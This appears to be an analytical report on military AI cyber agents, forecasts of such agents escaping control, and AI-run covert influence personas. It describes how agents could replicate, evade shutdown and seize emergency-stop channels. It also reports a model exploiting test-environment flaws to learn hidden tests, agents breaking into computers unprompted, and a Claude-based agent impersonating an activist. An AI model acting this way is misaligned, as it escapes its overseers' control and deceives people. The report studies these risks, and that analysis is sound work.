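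The Army could add other safeguards, such as an expiry date or a rehearsal on a replica of the target network. ARCYBER did not tell Biddle how it would prevent unintended damage. He expects the danger to depend on whether the Army can and will impose limits. That seems right, because the known requirements describe what the tool should do but set few limits on it.

### The agents ARCYBER already runs

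ARCYBER's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, describes much tighter supervision of his command's current agents. Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, has been building them since April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that when Eubank revealed the task force in August, the command had 17 agentic and cyber protection "mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day. The task force trains each agent for a specific job, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that an agent must then pass the command's job qualification before it gets a mission.

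Eubank told an Army conference on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. People check the agents' work daily and retrain them after mistakes. The agents began in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gradually moved onto the Army's part of the network. Eubank said that none of them "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In an earlier panel covered by the military communications association AFCEA, he said there were "no rogue things going on here". Eubank was describing his own command, and outsiders have no test results to check his statements against.

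Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and the task force keeps asking which tasks an agent could do alone. He has said the command is applying agents to both attacking and defending networks.

This gradual method relies on the Army's access to its own network, where supervisors can read the logs, isolate a machine and shut an agent down. They could do little of this on an adversary's network, and nobody can check an agent's work every day if it rarely reports. A clean record on the Army's network would show that the agents perform well under supervision, but it would be weak evidence of how they behave without it.

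Eubank also said the command had "purposely" avoided the most advanced commercial models, citing their cost and a lack of AI governance. If ECHOTRIBBLE's developer did the same, no outside company could monitor the agents or cut off their access to the model.

Project Griffin would give agents more freedom in defence. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the Army's monitoring platform already detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. Griffin would act on such detections within limits set by a human operator. It is unclear from this figure how many false alarms the platform raises, and they do more harm once software responds to them by itself. The Army received 108 submissions in a week and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin,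 AI Cyber Pilot*.

Pugh told AFCEA that Griffin's agents would respond with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. Eubank asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" The Army was still deciding which actions to allow on its own network in the month when the assessors chose a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, so a demand for minimal oversight on other people's networks looks premature.

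### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 12 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched an AI Acceleration Strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the United States would have an "'AI-first' warfighting force". One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is for developing and testing agents for battle management and decision support. According to Help Net Security, the project ranges from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

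ECHOTRIBBLE and Task Force Lexington fit this policy, although nothing public appears to place either formally under Agent Network. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, summed up the strategy's priority with the line "Speed defines victory in the AI era". *Forging the Future*, the U.S. Army's July 2025 account of ARCYBER's AI plans, says the command has an AI Governance Board responsible for ethics and compliance. It is not publicly known whether the board has reviewed ECHOTRIBBLE.

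### Civilian systems and poor judgement

Hyrum Anderson, co-founder of the AI security company Abundant, told The Intercept that an agent might well hit its target, but he worried about the route it would take. For example, an adversary might have placed its control servers inside an American water utility, and an agent that followed them there could take the utility down.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese state, has already worked through the routers of American homes and small businesses, according to Ziua News. An agent sent after such a group could first reach equipment owned by American civilians. Human hackers cross civilian machines too, but they can pause at an unfamiliar computer, look up its owner and ask a superior or a lawyer, while an agent ordered to stay quiet has to rely on its own judgement.

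William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, doubts that this judgement is good enough. He argues that the military trusts a 19-year-old Marine with live ammunition because the Marine knows enough about the world to recognise when he probably shouldn't do something. Marcellino said that "current public AI technology" lacks this knowledge, so better models could weaken his objection. But the Marine also has officers nearby and can be court-martialled, and a better model wouldn't add either of these checks.

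David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, calls it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats. His opposition is expected, since he founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but his concern has precedent. In 2026, agents that had not been told to attack anything broke into Hugging Face and Australian government computers. Some forecasters expect military agents to escape control altogether.

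Enthusiasts for AI agents have related worries. In Defense One (2026), a speaker named Pashkov says he has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he says the danger is a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements come close to that description, except that whoever set the triggers would still be responsible for the first decision.

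### The argument from machine speed

The Army replies that its adversaries will not wait. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff, says the Army runs and defends its network at human speed while adversaries work "at machine speed". Pugh adds that hostile users will try to do harm with the technology whatever rules the United States adopts. He wants the Army to be able to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks.

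Events since October have strengthened the Army's premise. Its argument depends more on the speed of attacks than on who launches them. ARTEX, the framework that Vapor Panda used, has appeared in further intrusions, and the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers using it had in some cases gained privileged access in less than three hours. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, the news site Nextgov reported that attackers had used ARTEX against the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, *The New York Times* in December linked ARTEX to suspected Chinese intrusions into FBI and Agriculture Department systems. The FBI's alert did not attribute those breaches to China, and Beijing denies responsibility.

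Speed is a strong argument for Project Griffin, because a defender who needs a person to approve each response could lose a network before that person logs in. It is a weaker argument for ECHOTRIBBLE, because an attacker usually chooses when to begin and human approval can be quick. GTG-1002's operators needed only minutes for their share of the work. A fast offensive tool would be most useful for disabling the servers behind an attack in progress.

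Secrecy explains the requirements better. An agent that rarely transmits is harder to detect, and one inside an air-gapped network can't ask for permission. The Army could require approval wherever an agent can safely communicate, and reserve full autonomy for networks where it can't. CFIC's published requirement of minimal oversight doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

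## Forecasts of military agents that escape control

An operator loses control of an agent when it can no longer direct, stop or recall it. Under ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements, the Army would accept a temporary loss of control inside air-gapped networks. Two groups of researchers argue that the loss could become permanent, and an agent could keep copying itself and attacking long after its government wanted it to stop. There is no public evidence that this has happened to any state, so their arguments rest on what agents can do now and how fast they are improving.

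### Dubber and Lazar's argument

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) uses the term MAICA for a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar think that AI safety researchers have worried too vaguely about superintelligence, and that military ethicists have concentrated on armed robots. A MAICA that escaped control would be neither a superintelligence nor an armed robot. They count an event as a catastrophic risk if it would cause enormous losses, even when its probability is low or unknown, so they have to show that such an escape is credible, but not that it is likely.

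Their first premise is that states will be able to build such agents. They go through the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an attack, and find AI tools that can do most of the work in the first six stages. The gap is in the seventh stage, where the attacker has to decide what to do inside the network. They propose filling it with an "operations module", a planning model that would direct specialised models for research, coding and other jobs. They admit that a reliable, autonomous version is technically possible but does not yet exist.

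The framework used against Taiwan did part of this job, but only for four days and against a target someone had chosen. Tools that work separately may also fail when combined. If each of the seven stages had a 90% chance of success and the agent had only one try at each, the attack would succeed slightly less than half the time.

The second premise is that rivalry will push states to build MAICAs. Governments already threaten infrastructure as a means of coercion, so Dubber and Lazar expect them to aim the agents at electricity, fuel and water. They also suggest that a MAICA could serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed a government or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. In a race, states would field the agents before testing them fully.

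ECHOTRIBBLE is some evidence for this premise, because the Army asked for minimal oversight while it was still deciding what its supervised agents could do alone. The dead hand is more doubtful. A deterrent works only if adversaries know about it, yet Dubber and Lazar themselves point out that a software flaw loses its value to an attacker who discloses it. A state could announce such a system without explaining how it worked, but its adversaries might not believe it.

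The third premise concerns cyberspace, where escaped software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition. A drone that escapes its operator's control soon runs out of one or the other. Dubber and Lazar describe a model split between machines in many countries, with spare copies of every part. If defenders removed some machines, the rest would replace them. Defenders would have to find every part and could never be sure that they had. They concede that such a model would be slow, because its parts would have to exchange data over unreliable connections, but Dubber and Lazar treat this as an engineering problem that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years.

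### Whether the copies could survive

The argument depends most on the third premise. Without it, a runaway MAICA would resemble NotPetya, which did enormous damage before its victims rebuilt their systems. Dubber and Lazar call self-directed replication the "decisive differentiator" between a rogue MAICA and a rogue physical weapon.

This premise could fail because suitable hardware is scarce. If a copy needs specialised chips to plan, it can run in relatively few places, where their owners may notice it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the first system of this kind would need tens to hundreds of H100s, the expensive Nvidia chips found in data centres. Most of the internet's billions of devices are far weaker. A router could hold a small fragment of a model, but a network of routers would probably run the model too slowly to carry out an attack. The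 idea of a working agent spread over billions of devices is an extrapolation from research on distributed models.

Dubber and Lazar answer the related objection that such large files would give the copies away. They note that intruders have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without timely detection, and argue that a MAICA could install full copies only on idle, powerful machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This reply is only partly convincing. The largest models take up terabytes, and while copying a file is a single event, a running model uses chips and electricity that somebody is paying for as long as it works.

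But hardware may not protect defenders for long. The institute cites research that found a single gaming graphics card can run models about as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. The third premise is therefore weak for the first MAICAs but becomes stronger with time if a year-old model can survive against defenders who have newer ones.

Critics also object that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. Dubber and Lazar answer that software can navigate computer networks more easily than a battlefield because networks follow well-specified protocols. They add that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused over $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. The worms are good evidence that software needs little intelligence to be destructive, but WannaCry contained a kill switch that stopped it, so they are poor evidence that such software can persist.

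### Tools that could become threat actors

In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a forecast of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. Its researchers summarise it in *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security. A HACCA could run a complex campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The institute counts an agent as a HACCA only if it can at least match an operation by ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. This is the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and roughly what a sophisticated criminal gang can do. At the top level, a major power can commit 1,000 people and $1 billion to one operation.

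The report treats a HACCA first as a tool, which a state or gang uses for its own ends. If the operator loses control, the HACCA becomes a threat actor in its own right, with nobody to negotiate with or deter. A HACCA without human support would have to master five tactics:

- establishing and maintaining its infrastructure
- coordinating and commanding its copies
- acquiring computing power and money
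- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving its abilities

An operator can take over some of these tasks, such as providing the servers, but every contact gives investigators something to trace. The institute expects this to push even obedient systems towards more autonomy.

The institute describes three ways operators could lose control of military agents. In the first, misalignment, the agent pursues something other than what its operator intended. An agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. In the second, an adversary sabotages the agent or captures its command channel and turns the agent against its owner. In the third, many agents interact and small errors cascade between them, as happened with automated trading programs in the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets.

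Sabotage makes the other two harder to guard against. An emergency stop is the obvious protection against a misaligned agent, but an enemy who found the stop could disable the agent or use the same channel to take control of it. The operator has to make the stop strong enough to work on an agent skilled at defeating defences, and also hide it from other states. Nobody has publicly shown that this is possible for such an agent.

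Less also has to go wrong for a military agent to become misaligned than for an ordinary one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists dangerous properties from the literature, including autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and situational awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the ability to hide behaviour from overseers. Commercial developers try to keep most of these properties out of their products, but a military customer may request them because a clandestine agent has to hide and survive a defender's attempts to remove it. As the institute's researchers point out in Just Security, the systems best at defeating an adversary's defences would also be the most likely to be able to resist their own operators.

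*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the final stage as "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, acquire computing power and keep running after their original task ends. No single authority can then shut them all down. Investigators could still attribute the agents' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, so a state might be held responsible for attacks it was trying to stop.

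### Accidental contact with nuclear systems

The institute worries more about an accident than a deliberate war, because it does not expect HACCAs to make governments more willing to start one. Some satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an agent sent to disrupt an ordinary military system could reach equipment that a government needs to command its nuclear weapons. If the defenders found the agent during a crisis, they might think the attacker was preparing a first strike.

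A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, American leaders would have to detect the launch, judge its purpose and decide whether to fire their own missiles before losing them. An attack on banks or hospitals, however damaging, would leave governments more time to use hotlines and other diplomatic channels.

HACCAs would raise the risk partly by making attacks on military networks cheaper and therefore more frequent. HACCAs also fail in less predictable ways than ordinary malware. States with poor intelligence about an adversary's nuclear systems would be the most likely to hit those systems by mistake.

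Senior American commanders have called the current cyber threat to nuclear command "fairly minimal", largely because the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation is gradually removing that protection. Several things would still have to go wrong at once for the scenario to happen. It requires less progress in AI than a permanent runaway does, because the agent would not need to support itself or resist shutdown. An obedient agent that misread one network could be enough.

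### Reworking the forecast of 2028 to 2030

The institute based its dates on task horizons. An agent's task horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The institute chose a month of work at 50 per cent success as its rough threshold for a HACCA and estimated when two existing trends would reach it.

The forecast for software tasks started from GPT-5.2, which had a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach a month in late 2028. The forecast for hacking tasks started from a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach a month in the second quarter of 2030.

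Both doubling times now look too long. METR, the evaluation organisation that produced the software measurements, later found that horizons were doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). From the institute's starting points, a four-month doubling time would bring the software date forward to summer 2027 and the hacking date to about the end of that year. The hacking date is based on the assumption that agents improve at hacking as fast as they do at METR's tasks.

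Readers can repeat the calculation with other figures. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the starting horizon. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach the target. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours (the institute used 192, which makes little difference). The horizon has to grow 10.4 times to get from 16 hours to 167, which takes 3.4 doublings.

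| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 5.75 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 40 hours, 50% success | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |

The last row reflects newer evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week-long figure is for 50 per cent success, agents would reach month-long tasks around July 2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 if the doubling time is seven months.

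Progress could also speed up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The investigation used a different measure of capability, so its finding does not mean that task horizons will double twice as fast, but it is a reason not to treat 3.6 months as a lower limit for the doubling time.

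### Why task length is a weak guide

A one-month horizon would not by itself make an agent a HACCA, which the institute defines as doing the work of ten people over several months. Ten people working for three months put in thirty months of labour. An agent that had to do all of this as one continuous task would need nearly five more doublings, or another 20 months at one doubling every four months. Agents can divide some of the work between them, so the required horizon is somewhere between one month and thirty, but nobody knows where.

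Success half the time is also a low standard for an operation that has to stay hidden. A failed attempt in a software test does little harm, but one conspicuous mistake in a real network can alert the defender and end the campaign. If a campaign has ten moments at which an error would expose it, and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it would stay hidden to the end in only about 60 per cent of campaigns. Horizons shrink when evaluators demand more reliability. GPT-5.2's fell from over six hours at 50 per cent success to 55 minutes at 80 per cent.

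Some parts of an attack tolerate more failure. An agent can search for software flaws on its own computers and fail a thousand times without anybody noticing. For this work, the cost of each success matters more than the success rate, so cheaper models could make an attack practical before time horizons reach a month.

The tests are weighted towards work that a computer can check automatically. METR's update included some tasks that required judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A clandestine campaign depends heavily on such judgement, for example about whether an administrator has become suspicious or whether to wait. It also faces an opponent who changes the network and sets traps, which most software tests do not include.

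The scores can also be misleading. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, because the model had exploited flaws in the test environment to learn what the hidden tests contained. Skill at finding such flaws might be useful for hacking, but it makes task length an unreliable measure of what the model can complete honestly.

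Agents perform much worse on ordinary work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on data published by OpenAI, reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. This puts the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work at around three hours or less, far below the working week in METR's tests. If the horizon starts at three hours and doubles every four months, it would need almost six doublings, or about two years, to reach a month of work.

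In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff gave the agents harder work. Still, a hidden intrusion is more like messy office work than a test with an answer key. The institute's original range of 2028 to 2030 therefore remains reasonable for a real HACCA, even though the benchmark trend behind it now points to 2027 or early 2028.

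### Why a runaway agent might not last

States have good reasons to keep such agents under control. Decades of cyber operations between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation, and no government treated NotPetya as grounds for war. Officials who want to keep avoiding escalation need to be able to stop an operation. Fear of retaliation is likely to restrain them most in sabotage and less in espionage, where they expect a milder response. It restrains them only before release, because an escaped agent has no reason to share that fear.

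The agent would then have to support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that its revenue must cover the costs of running the model, storing data and using outside services. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of these costs. Each day in October, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work at the company's public prices, and agents worked about 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher. That works out to roughly $420 a shift, so ten agents working day and night would cost nearly $400,000 a month.

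A government could easily afford this. A runaway agent would have to earn or steal the money, or hijack the chips. Theft on the necessary scale is possible, since North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but they had a state to protect them. The institute also cites tests in which agents could rent cloud servers but failed every identity check.

For these reasons the institute thinks early HACCAs would be unlikely to sustain themselves and might "burn out early". A survivor would also have to keep pursuing the same goal while its operator tried to reprogram it or shut it down. The institute thinks authorities could plausibly contain even a self-sustaining population without ever eliminating it, much as they do with cybercrime. It regards worse outcomes, such as a rogue agent that buys protection from a weak government, as highly speculative. It still recommends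 preparing for them, because there might be little warning before agents learned to support themselves.

### Amodei's warning about swarms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a much earlier date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reacts to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times the highest estimate for NotPetya.

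He writes that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover if it had greater capabilities than the Hugging Face agents and a similar level of misalignment. He wrote in September 2026, so his window runs from March to September 2027. He bases that window on the accelerating pace of AI development and gives no other calculation. He is not discussing military agents, but a state's swarm could presumably fail in the same way.

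Amodei was arguing that the whole industry should develop AI more slowly, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. But the slowdown would apply to Anthropic too, and he acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened there.

A botnet avoids part of the hardware problem that weakens Dubber and Lazar's argument. Most of the hijacked computers would need only a small program, and the agents could run on a few powerful machines, but those machines would be obvious targets for defenders. "The entire internet" is also an enormous extrapolation from an incident with about 1,200 agents. Amodei's window includes July 2027, when METR's trend would reach month-long tasks, but this adds little support for his date because both forecasts assume that recent progress will continue.

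## Covert influence through AI-run personas

An AI agent can take part in a covert operation by opening a social media account, posing as a nurse or a student, and arguing for whatever its operator wants people to believe. Military planners and propaganda companies hope to run such personas in large numbers. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but much less evidence that covert campaigns using it have changed public opinion.

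### From repeated slogans to personas with memories

Older campaigns relied on staff who ran many accounts by hand, or on simple programs that posted the same text from many accounts. According to the news site The Record, Chinese state-backed accounts recycled stock photographs and repeated identical lines during the 2019 Hong Kong protests, which made them easy to spot. Investigators could look for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent.

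Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a possible successor to these networks. Their paper, which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to replies and to signals from the platform
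- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

A persona with a memory could keep its life story consistent, mentioning a sick parent in March and a funeral in May. If someone challenged its argument, it could answer the objection instead of repeating a slogan. A second persona might then agree in different words while a third raised a mild doubt, and the exchange would look like a conversation between neighbours.

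Some of these features are already in use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. The operators shared a Claude-based agent with long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI. The operation still fell short of a swarm, because a committee approved content and managers reviewed it.

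In an earlier commercial operation with more than 100 personas, Claude also decided when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts, according to Candid.Technology.

### The Special Operations Command wish list

In August 2025 The Intercept published extracts from a wish list of technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included "multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" (an LLM is a large language model) to increase the scale of SOCOM's campaigns to influence foreign audiences. SOCOM argued that the internet moves too fast for military staff to keep up.

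The system would collect posts, analyse them and reply in line with the campaign's objectives. It would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly messages to cite, possibly including its own. SOCOM also wanted access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who tried to discredit its messages, so that it could target them with a tailored message. Access to systems could mean breaking into them, but the published extracts are unclear on this. Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulated people and on models of whole societies.

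American law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at audiences in the United States. The rule is hard to follow online because Americans can read posts written for Indonesians. SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard said the command's operations do not target the American public and that Pentagon rules require human oversight and decision-making for all such tools. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the reason for buying the agents, because the number of replies would depend on how many people were available to approve them.

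The extracts do not say whether the messages would be labeled as American, but those in earlier campaigns were not. In 2022 researchers exposed a previously little-noticed network of fake accounts run by US Central Command. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly run a campaign against a Chinese Covid vaccine that the World Health Organization considered safe and effective.

Lessard confirmed that SOCOM was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities", but The Intercept names no contractor or budget for the agents. The purchasing period ends between 2030 and 2032, so the list is evidence of what SOCOM wanted in 2025. It does not establish that the command had such a system then or has acquired one since.

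### GoLaxy's claims and capabilities

GoLaxy is a Beijing company affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, uncovered 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. *The New York Times* reported on the documents in August 2025, and Vanderbilt published them the next month as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

GoLaxy says publicly that it gathers data and analyses public sentiment. But it privately claimed that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, could reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government and target individual internet users, according to the *Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. An analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation, found a system designed to watch Taiwanese politicians, follow public opinion during elections and run campaigns to divide Taiwanese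 society, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

It is less certain how much of this GoLaxy has done. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company was "already undertaking such operations". Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says only that GoLaxy "seems to be" doing so. Companies exaggerate to win customers and funding, so their own documents are weak evidence of what a product can do. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, describes GoLaxy as a firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. Defense One (2025) reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company.

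*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, is the most careful assessment of the GoLaxy documents. It compares them with Chinese procurement records and company websites. Researchers have found that the fake accounts in the documents were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems appeared to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money.

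Detection by Western platforms also pushed the company away from mass automation and toward personas that each behave like one person living in one place. This makes coordination harder to notice, but each account takes more work, so detection can limit a campaign's size even when it misses individual accounts.

Ohlberg points out that GoLaxy is one of many such firms. Thousands of Chinese government offices pay companies to monitor online opinion at home, and often to steer it. Most of these companies' systems still rely on human commenters. Few of their staff write foreign languages well, so language models may help them more abroad than in China.

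The documents are therefore good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build. The evidence that it ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan is weaker, and none of these reports measures whether its posts changed anyone's mind.

### The case for offensive campaigns and the case against

Some Western analysts want the United States to use agents for influence operations too. In *Channeling Augustus*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that rivals already use AI against the United States, which has been slow to go on the offensive. He thinks Americans have focused too much on writing content and too little on choosing who should see it and when. Censorship has split the internet along national lines, and agents could find the important sources in each country, notice shifts in opinion and suggest when to release a message.

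Yayboke says the United States should never use these tools at home, the content should never encourage harm to civilians, and people should control the process at several points. But he writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets, which leaves open how much deception he would accept. He offers no evidence that better timing changes opinion. He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

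William Marcellino of RAND doubted that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would have enough judgement, but he told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms would win such a contest. Social media often rewards outrage and fear, which manipulators can exploit freely, while a democracy that wants to stay honest would have to avoid impersonation and deception.

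Their main worry is a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm of personas could post the same view in many unconnected communities. A crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members form their views independently, but readers may count a thousand personas run by one operator as a thousand separate opinions.

Schroeder and colleagues also fear that personas could harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, and that large amounts of invented text could end up in the training data of future AI models. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose duplicated articles attract few human readers, as an early sign of the training-data problem. They say all these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

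Critics of the SOCOM plan doubt that the agents would work well. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned that outsiders can easily divert agents, which might then publish material their operator never intended. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who once advised the Pentagon, said that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". He expects a model's output to repeat what planners already believe about a country they barely know.

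### What the persuasion experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for AI's persuasive power. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the preprint in June and later added a follow-up. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

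In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

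| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

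In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation about 21 pence above the control group's, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

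A persona that answers every comment with 300 words in under a second does not look like a citizen, and participants in the experiment found the slower AI more human. A covert operator would probably have to give up the speed and length that gave the AI its advantage, but would still have an AI as persuasive as a champion debater and could run many copies at once.

The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also did not detect any effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment.

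Most importantly, the researchers paid people to join a conversation, whereas a persona on social media has to find someone willing to talk and keep them from scrolling on. The average shift in a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If a campaign persuaded one adult in a thousand to have such a conversation, and each shifted by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.013 points. Several months later, the shift would have shrunk to about 0.002 points.

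Repeated conversations might have a larger combined effect, but the study did not test this. Rival campaigns and people's existing loyalties would reduce the effect. The experiments show that AI can be highly persuasive once someone is listening, but not whether a covert campaign can get enough people to listen.

### How far real campaigns have reached

The best-known older campaign was run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. Researchers cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that it reached a narrow audience, with 1 per cent of users accounting for 70 per cent of the exposure, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People wrote that material, so AI agents might have done better.

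Campaigns that use AI have also drawn little attention so far. Investigators often grade them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. It measures how far content spreads, which is easier to observe than whether readers change their minds.

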